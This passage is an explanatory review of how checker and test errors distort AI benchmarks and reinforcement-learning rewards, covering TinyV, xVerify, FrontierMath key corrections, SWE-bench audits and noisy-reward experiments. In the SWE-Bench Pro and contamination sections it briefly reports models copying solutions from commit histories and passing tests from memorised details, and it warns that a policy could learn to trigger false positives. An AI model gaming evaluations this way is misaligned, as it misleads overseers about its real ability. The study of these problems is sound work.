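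Certified rewrites show which forms of an answer a checker can't handle, but not how often models produce those forms. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied real responses in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker often used in training, rejected about 226,000 responses with a boxed answer.

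Xu and colleagues then had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, check the rejected responses. They counted a response as a false negative only if both models labeled it correct. About 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, met this standard. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They did not manually check the responses that only one model or neither had accepted, so they may have missed other false negatives.

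The 38% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, although the abstract describes it as a share of all model responses. The FNR is instead the share of correct responses that were rejected. The model produced about a million responses and the checker accepted at most about 780,000, so the 87,000 false negatives imply an FNR of at least 10%. Like precision, the share of rejections that are mistaken depends on how many problems the model solves. If a checker has an FNR of 10% and no false positives, 9% of its rejections are mistaken for a model that solves half the problems, and 66% for one that solves 95%.

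The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key. For one problem, the key was a full sentence stating that a stopped clock shows the correct time more often, and the model answered "stopped". Formatting came second, followed by notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). These findings differ from Xin's, where spacing and punctuation dominate, and are a better guide to what models write. However, the labels reflect a lenient standard. The researchers' examples of equivalent answers include 1.3% where the key is 1.27%, which a strict examiner might mark wrong.

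### What the false negatives cost in training

Xu and colleagues next trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, using eight rollouts per prompt. They rewarded the policies according to Prime Verifier's verdicts, which the language models checked afterwards. On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. By the end of training, 46.7% of the prompts for one policy and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one false negative.

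Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight rollouts for about 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. In the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing because every rollout received a reward of zero.

Random errors would rarely have this effect. If a checker rejected each correct rollout with 10% probability, it would reject both of two correct rollouts only 1% of the time. Here, 65 of every 100 prompts had at least one correct rollout, and the checker rejected every correct rollout on 15 of those 65. The errors cluster because the checker compares all the rollouts for a prompt with the same reference answer, and an awkwardly written reference can make it reject correct answers every time.

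Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They use a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) to measure how far the policy moves in one training step, and derive that it moves further with error-free rewards. Their experiments are better evidence, because the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the difference in success rate between the two policies is the same before and after the step.

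### A second verifier for rejected answers

To correct these wrongful rejections, the researchers trained TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, and returns "True" or "False". The training system runs it only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, so it can overturn a rejection but never an acceptance.

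The table gives the final accuracy of policies that Xu and colleagues trained with and without TinyV.

| Policy | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% | 54.46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% | 57.17% |
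| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% | 59.97% |

The average gain was 2.6 points for the first policy and 2.8 for the second, and training took only about 6% longer per step. Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers assembled from problems whose answers Prime Verifier tends to reject. On the other three benchmarks, the first policy gained an average of 0.2 points and the second 1.6. The AMC percentages correspond to a set of 83 questions, so the first policy answered one fewer correctly and the second four more.

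Those three benchmarks may understate TinyV's benefit because Prime Verifier also graded them. Training on Prime Verifier's verdicts teaches a policy to write answers in the forms that verifier accepts, which raises the policy's score without improving its mathematics. A policy trained with TinyV has less need to learn those forms. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, so the form of an answer matters less there.

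Developers often avoid false negatives by training only on problems with simple numerical answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 such problems from a different dataset. The two resulting policies scored 53.01% and 55.82% on HardVerify-Math, lower than even the policies trained on harder-to-check problems with Prime Verifier alone. The datasets also differ in other ways, so ease of checking may not be the only cause.

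Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's own FPR. An answer passes if either verifier accepts it, so adding TinyV can raise the combined FPR but not lower it. If Prime Verifier produces almost no false positives, the combined FPR is close to TinyV's. Methods that correct the training update for a known FNR avoid this risk because they don't change the verdicts.

### How accurate a trained checker can be

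*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to replace rule-based checkers. Each model reads the whole response, finds the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. GPT-4o and human annotators labelled the training data, which consisted of responses from 15 language models to questions from 17 datasets.

On the main test set, the smallest xVerify model correctly judged 96.9% of answers, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. Much of this difference comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, for which Math-Verify is poorly suited. On mathematics alone, xVerify scored 94.6% and Math-Verify 86.7%.

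Chen and colleagues also tested the verifiers on datasets that were absent from the training data. They report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and together these allow an estimate of the error rates on the mathematics questions:

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 score | Estimated recall | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 87.7% | 64.2% | 51–55% | 2–4% |
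| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 91.9% | 80.0% | 75–80% | 3–5% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 95.7% | 90.2% | 91–98% | 3–5% |

The estimates are ranges because the share of correct answers in the test, about 20% to 21.5%, has to be inferred from the scores of all the verifiers. They suggest that the larger xVerify model accepts far more correct answers than Math-Verify, with little change in false positives. Accuracy shows little of this improvement because about four fifths of the answers are wrong, and both verifiers reject nearly all of those.

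xVerify's advantage over Math-Verify shrinks on test sets that other researchers built. Zhao and colleagues report average accuracies across four of these sets of 84.0% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify model and 65.8% for Math-Verify. On VerifyBench-Hard, which has the hardest mix of answers, the gap was only 7 points (83.1% and 76.0%).

Making a verifier more accurate doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement when it is used as a reward. In *TinyV*, recovering many correct rollouts that had been rejected raised average scores by less than 3 points. New false positives could also offset part of the gain.

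Suppose TinyV had an FPR of 3%, at the low end of the estimates for xVerify, and its errors were independent. It would then accept at least one of eight wrong rollouts 22% of the time. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, 35% of prompts had no correct rollout, so the policy would be rewarded only for wrong answers on nearly 8% of all prompts. TinyV could at best restore a useful signal on the 15% of prompts where Prime Verifier had rejected every correct rollout. The benefit would still be larger than the harm, but not by much, and it could disappear if the policy learned to trigger false positives.

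### Wrong answer keys

All of these methods depend on the reference answer being correct. If it contains the wrong number, a certified rewrite will repeat the mistake, and a judge that compares answers with the reference will accept that number and reject the correct one.

A wrong answer key causes both false negatives and false positives. Suppose the correct answer is 15 but the key has 12. The checker rejects every correct attempt and accepts any that arrives at 12, perhaps through the same mistake that produced the key. The FNR on this problem is 100%, so J equals −FPR, which is negative if any attempt arrives at 12.

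FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Models submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, which avoids most of the formatting problems described above. However, some of the problems themselves are faulty. Expert mathematicians reviewed each one, but after a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction.

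The true share was much higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists these changes, with Tier 4 containing the hardest problems:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
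|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems after the update | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from other faults, such as ambiguous questions, so the review found at most 42% of the answer keys to be wrong. If a third of the keys had been wrong, a system that solved every problem would have scored about 67% on the old version.

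Scores on the corrected version are well above that level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% on Tier 4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, before the correction.

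The new keys can explain only a small part of that rise. Even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had wrong keys and Opus 4.5 got no credit for any of them, a 10% score on the full set would correspond to about 16% on the 31 sound problems. Measuring the correction's effect exactly would require grading the same model on both versions.

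## Software tests that mis-score coding models on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the most widely used coding benchmark, runs software tests to score a model's bug fixes. It can't compare them with an answer key because two correct fixes for the same bug may not share a line of code. The tests reject some correct fixes for differing from the developers' fix, and accept some wrong ones because no test covers the faulty part.

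### How the tests score a patch

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an issue (a report of a bug or a request for a feature) that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The developers' own patch is the reference solution.

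The verifier applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' patch. They check whether the model resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' patch. They check whether the model broke something that used to work.

The model's patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The model never sees the tests.

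The developers wrote these tests to check their own patch, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task, pylint-4551, whose tests are too narrow. The task is to make a diagram tool show the type hints in a program. The developers' patch added a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A model that fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram.

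Other tests are too wide, meaning they check for things the issue didn't ask for. The patch behind sympy-18199 resolved three separate issues in one function. The task description contains only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

A test suite can also be too weak to catch a wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes such a patch for sympy-22714, an issue in the algebra library SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) as having imaginary coordinates. The coding agent CodeStory wrote a patch that skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. SymPy then accepts ordinary points, but it also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it should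 reject. The patch passed because the tests don't include such a point.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear issues and for tests that reject valid fixes, with three people reviewing each task. That August, it released SWE-bench Verified, the resulting set of 500 tasks, which became a standard part of model announcements.

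Epoch AI later reviewed the set and was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks (25 to 50) were flawed. One of its reasons was that every task comes from a change that the project's maintainers had accepted. This is good evidence that the reference patches work, but it doesn't show that the tests accept other correct patches.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit with a worse result and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The task counts and the last column below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

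| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks chosen because o3 often failed them. A test that rejects most correct patches makes a task hard to pass, so choosing tasks this way is an efficient way to find such tests. Applying the same percentage to all 500 tasks would give 297 flawed ones, which is almost certainly far too many. Because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can find from the issue or remember.

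However, the audit was very unlikely to find weak tests, because they make a task easier to pass and most tasks with them would have been among the 362 that OpenAI left out. The 82 flawed tasks are a reasonable count of the worst false negatives, but they provide very little evidence about false positives.

If no correct patch written without knowledge of the tests could pass any of the 82 tasks, a perfect system that had never seen the benchmark would pass the other 418 and score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On this assumption, such a system could beat the best score by only 2.7 points, although 19.1 points remained.

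The ceiling is approximate. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model may sometimes guess the right function name from the style of the surrounding code. An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. Either many of these tasks are easier than the reviewers thought, or the model had some knowledge of what the tests expect.

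Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" without explaining the label, and still cites the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. It leaves out 16 that don't work reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need network access, since a correct patch can fail on such tasks for reasons unrelated to the code.

### How contamination hides false negatives

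SWE-bench's issues, patches and tests are public, and many developers train models on public code, so the benchmark may be contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark.

One of them was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a web framework, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. It then included the parameter in its patch and passed the tests.

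To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could adapt its questions as it went. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue. From a task's ID number alone, Gemini could output the rule that the developers had changed and the lines where it appeared. OpenAI published examples but didn't count the affected tasks, so the extent of contamination in each model is unknown.

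People usually expect contamination to inflate scores, but it can also make narrow tests look better than they are. The tests are right to accept a correct patch that includes `edit_only`, but they would reject an equally correct patch from a model that hadn't memorized the parameter.

Suppose system A has never seen the benchmark and writes a correct patch for 90% of the issues. It fails all 82 flawed tasks and passes 376 of the others, for a score of 75%. System B writes a correct patch for only 85% of the issues, but it passes 60 of the flawed tasks because it has memorized what their tests require. It passes 415 tasks in total, for a score of 83%. The tests reject about 16% of A's correct patches but only 2% of B's, so anyone who measured the false-negative rate on B's patches alone would conclude that the tests were nearly perfect.

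There is some evidence that familiarity matters on ordinary tasks too. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a benchmark of newer issues. The best agent tested on it solved 22.96% of the issues from projects in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The four-point gap could be partly chance, and developers may also have tuned their agents on the SWE-bench projects without training on the solutions.

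### SWE-Bench Pro has similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer tasks from 41 projects. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists contamination first among the problems the benchmark was designed to address. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

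OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), after auditing the 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. From these two counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

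Unlike the February audit, this one also counted weak tests, which make a task too easy. The calculation below separates them from the other faults, such as overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks where weak tests were the main fault | About 30 | About 69 |
| Tasks with other faults | About 170 | About 180 |
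| Highest score if nobody can pass those with other faults | 77% | 75% |

The best model had already scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks in the first column, or 36 of the 180 in the second. Models can therefore pass some broken tasks, perhaps by guessing well, remembering the solution or finding it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue.

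The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which OpenAI's engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often as the other review did. Weak tests are harder to notice than a missing function name, because a reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass. The engineers also didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of weak tests could be higher than their count.

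OpenAI chose the tasks for its audits, hired the reviewers and used its own models to find suspicious cases, and it competes with the other companies whose models these benchmarks compare. However, it was criticising first a task set it had built and then its own recommendation. The examples are also easy to check because the issues and tests are public.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently audits all of SWE-Bench Pro and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. OpenAI's figure of 30% also counts weak tests, which the post leaves out. Without those, OpenAI's figures drop to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

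### Wrong patches that the tests accept

To find false positives, researchers have to examine patches that passed. *SWE-Bench+* (October 2024) reported a manual check of the 112 passing patches from an early agent, SWE-Agent with GPT-4, on SWE-bench Verified. The agent had passed 22.4% of the tasks, but 12.5% of the passing patches were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. Reading patches by hand is slow, and two later studies generated new tests instead.

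*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for each task, then ran them on the reference patch and the patches of 45 agents from the December 2024 leaderboard. If a patch and the reference behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They were too weak for seaborn-3010, where the task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the resulting lists had different lengths. Its patch passed the original test, which has values missing from both x and y, but failed when values were missing only from x.

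Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with weak tests. Of the 584 patches by agents that had passed these tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads test results from a log. It had sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test, which corrupted the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. The repair exposed 79 wrong patches, and the two methods together found 169.

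The 15.7% applies only to the 26 tasks where the researchers had already found a problem. According to the published leaderboard, the 45 agents had about 7,500 accepted patches, so the 169 wrong ones are about 2% of them. The average agent lost 0.7 points.

Wang and colleagues found far more errors in a smaller group of agents. They ran every test in each project on all 877 accepted patches from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own patch, so it can miss damage elsewhere. With the full set of tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed, even after the researchers excluded unreliable tests and tests of coding style.

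They then used a language model to write tests that would pass on one patch and fail on the other. These tests revealed a difference from the reference in 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 by hand:

- 22 were wrong.
- 4 were correct.
- 51 were uncertain, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed.

If the same share of all 260 patches is wrong, that is about 74 patches. Another 23, not among the 260, failed the full developer tests, bringing the total to about 97, or 11% of the accepted patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that this inflates the three agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in their abstract).

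This estimate depends heavily on counting all the uncertain patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would rise to about 31%. Neither extreme is likely, but more testing can't establish how many are correct until someone decides what the software should do.

The 97 wrong acceptances correspond to an FPR of at least 13%. The tests rejected 623 of the three agents' 1,500 attempts. If all 623 were wrong, the tests accepted 97 of 720 wrong attempts. Any false negatives among the 623 would make the FPR higher.

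Yu and colleagues probably found a smaller share of wrong patches because they didn't run the projects' other tests, which exposed most of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues confirmed directly. Yu and colleagues' method also misses a wrong patch if GPT-4o doesn't generate a test that exposes it. Both studies looked at patches from agents that were trying to fix the issue, so neither measures how many wrong patches that pass the tests a deliberate search could find.

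### Correct patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, for example because it is needlessly long or ignores the project's conventions. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens.

METR hired four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five AI models for 95 issues. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would any other contribution, without knowing which came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, all of which the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

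METR divided each model's merge rate by the 68% baseline, so a merge rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Not all of these rejected patches count as false positives in Yu and Wang's sense. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. If the patch didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, it was wrong and the tests missed the error. If the maintainers objected only to code quality, the patch was correct but not ready to merge. SWE-bench's tests don't measure code quality, so accepting such a patch is an error only if the score is supposed to show how much work an agent can finish without human help.

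The models were also at a disadvantage because, unlike human contributors, they could not revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better prompts and a chance to respond to feedback would fix many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore the patches' lack of new tests, which would normally count against a contribution.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues covered, or 3.7%. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random. Even for a random sample of this size, a 95% confidence interval would reach 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard, under which the tests weren't wrong to reject a patch that worked but was badly written. Neither of OpenAI's two detailed examples of unfair tests comes from the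 three projects in METR's study.

### Whether the scores still rank models correctly

People often defend flawed benchmarks by arguing that every model is scored on the same test, so the ranking should be right even if the scores are wrong. METR doesn't claim that its results make benchmarks useless for comparing models.

The re-testing studies mostly support this defence. Yu and colleagues report that 11 of 45 agents (24.4%) changed rank on SWE-bench Verified after their corrections, but no agent moved by more than two places, and those that swapped places had original scores within half a point of each other. The leader, an agent from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the second-placed agent, devlo, which had scored 54.2%. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.2 points, so the original order of agents with such close scores was weak evidence of which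 was better.

Wang and colleagues' three agents kept their order under every correction:

| Agent | Original score | After running all developer tests | After removing every patch that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The gap between the second and third agents shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 in the last column. The scores in that column are too low because it also excludes correct patches, but they show that the agents differed in how often their accepted patches departed from the reference.

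These results come from 2024 and early 2025, when the agents' scores were well below the ceiling and far apart. The defence is much weaker for the best models of 2026. Once two systems pass nearly all of the sound tasks, most of the difference between their scores comes from the 82 flawed ones. A lead on those tasks may reflect better memory of the reference patches or luckier guesses at function names. In the earlier example, contamination put the worse system 8 points ahead, and a larger benchmark with the same faults would still rank it first.

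The ranking can also depend on which standard of correctness people care about. METR converted its results into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
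| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place under the tests to joint last under the maintainers' review, mainly because the maintainers thought its code was lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. METR warns that its time horizon estimates for individual models are rough, since most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time. The tests may have ranked GPT-5 correctly on its ability to make code work, but a team that wanted patches needing little revision would have chosen the wrong model by relying on that ranking.

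## Training on randomly flipped rewards

Researchers measure how verifier errors affect training by randomly flipping some of a trusted verifier's verdicts and comparing the result with a training run on the original verdicts. They choose the false positive and false negative rates, so they know exactly how unreliable the reward is.

### Why J sets the speed of learning

With random errors, the formula for benchmark scores also gives the average reward of a single rollout, whose true reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

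expected reward = FPR + J × true reward.

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the expected mean is FPR + J·p, and the difference is

J × (true reward − p).

The constant FPR cancels. An error-free verifier would give (true reward − p), so random errors multiply the average learning signal by J. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, J is 0.6. If the policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, the reward for a correct rollout is on average 0.45 above the mean instead of 0.75, and the reward for a wrong one is 0.15 below it instead of 0.25.

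GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the combined factor, which is J times the standard deviation of the true rewards, divided by that of the verifier's rewards. At the same error rates, the factor is about 0.6 for prompts that the policy solves 25% or 50% of the time. It drops to 0.39 for prompts solved 5% of the time and to 0.28 for those solved 95% of the time, so random errors slow learning most on very hard and very easy prompts.

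### Competing reasoning modes

Rad and colleagues turn this calculation into a model of a whole training run. They group a policy's possible answers to a prompt into reasoning modes, which are recurring approaches such as a standard method or a typical mistake. Training makes modes with above-average rewards more common, much as natural selection does with traits. In the simplest version, with one correct mode and one wrong one, the probability w of a wrong answer changes at the rate

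−η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is 0, accuracy has no tendency to move either way.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers take over and accuracy falls towards zero.

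The model also predicts that if the policy never solves a prompt at the start of training, it won't learn to, because training can only amplify modes that already occur. If there are several correct modes, the one that is most common at the start displaces the others.

Rad and colleagues say that when J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, for example, they expect training to take roughly twice as many steps.

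They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and five runs per setting. The policy started at about 12.8% on 594 held-out problems. After 1,410 steps its accuracy was:

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
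| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The runs clearly show the three regimes. With a J of 0.7, the policy improved 73% as much as it did with perfect rewards. But the runs are too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The gaps at the last step could mean that noisy training is slower or that it levels off at a lower accuracy.

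At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their predictions about late training, but those predictions imply that false negatives should do more harm. They expect the share of wrong answers late in training to shrink in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if there are no false negatives, and only in proportion to 1/t if there are some.

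The result does fit their equation early in training, because of σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. On a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with an FNR of 70% accepts about 4% of rollouts, while the one with an FPR of 70% accepts about 74%. Rewards from the first verifier have a smaller standard deviation (0.19 compared with 0.44), so GRPO magnifies them more. In very large groups, this makes the learning signal 2.3 times as strong as with false positives. In groups of eight, it is only about 1.25 times as strong, because the verifier with false negatives accepts no rollouts in most groups.

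The same calculation favours the verifier with false positives once the policy succeeds on more than half of its attempts. The rule that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J may therefore hold only for hard prompts, at least when the errors are random. The experiment supporting the rule compares only one pair of settings, whose results differ by 1.4 points.

### Flips by question and flips by rollout

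Some policies learn well from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed all the rewards for randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. Without flips, it reached 75.85%. With 50% flipped, J is 0 and the policy didn't learn, as the model predicts.

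Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, collapsed when rewards were flipped on only 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so the model of reasoning modes predicts slower learning rather than collapse. That model describes the average of many small updates. Real updates also contain random errors, which some policies may withstand better than others.

Flipping a whole question is also a mild form of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared it with finer flips on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Every condition used a 10% flip probability but applied the flips to different sets of results. The table shows the average reward on 90 held-out problems at the end of training, scored without flips.

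| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4 runs) | 0.884 (3 runs) |
| Every test for every rollout in the group | 0.883 (6 runs) | 0.895 (3 runs) |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 0.881 (2 runs) | 0.869 (1 run) |
| Every test for one rollout | 0.863 (2 runs) | 0.835 (1 run) |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 (2 runs) | 0.864 (1 run) |

Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts lowers scores by 2 to 5 points, while flipping those of the whole group barely lowers them. Some settings have only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but GRPO's arithmetic gives good reason to expect a difference.

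When every reward in a group is flipped, each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the advantage of each correct rollout goes from +1.73 to −1.73, and that of each incorrect rollout goes from −0.58 to +0.58. At a flip rate of 10%, one update in ten points in the opposite direction. If all eight rollouts are correct, a flip does no damage, because eight identical rewards produce no gradient.

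Individual flips do damage in groups where every rollout is correct. If each of eight correct rollouts has a 10% chance of being rejected, at least one is rejected 57% of the time. When exactly one is rejected, that rollout's advantage is −2.65, and training pushes strongly against a correct answer. All-correct groups become common as the policy improves.

Plesner and colleagues tested much higher rates of whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, the loss stayed below 1 point up to a flip rate of 20%, reached 2 points at 30%, and grew substantially at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, single runs scored 60.0% without flips and 60.3% at a flip rate of 30%.

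Two features of the MBPP experiment probably make noise look less harmful than it would be in practice. First, the policy lost 0.25 for failing to write a code block, a penalty the researchers never flipped. Many early responses ran out of space before finishing, so part of the improvement came from an error-free signal about format. Second, the researchers redrew the flips each time a problem came up, whereas a faulty test suite would make the same mistake on every pass through the training data.

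### Larger losses with a KL penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues report much bigger losses from random errors. Their training objective subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs diverge from those of a reference model, here the policy before training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, multiplied by a coefficient β. It keeps the policy from drifting too far from a model that already writes sensible text, but it also works against what the policy learns from the reward.

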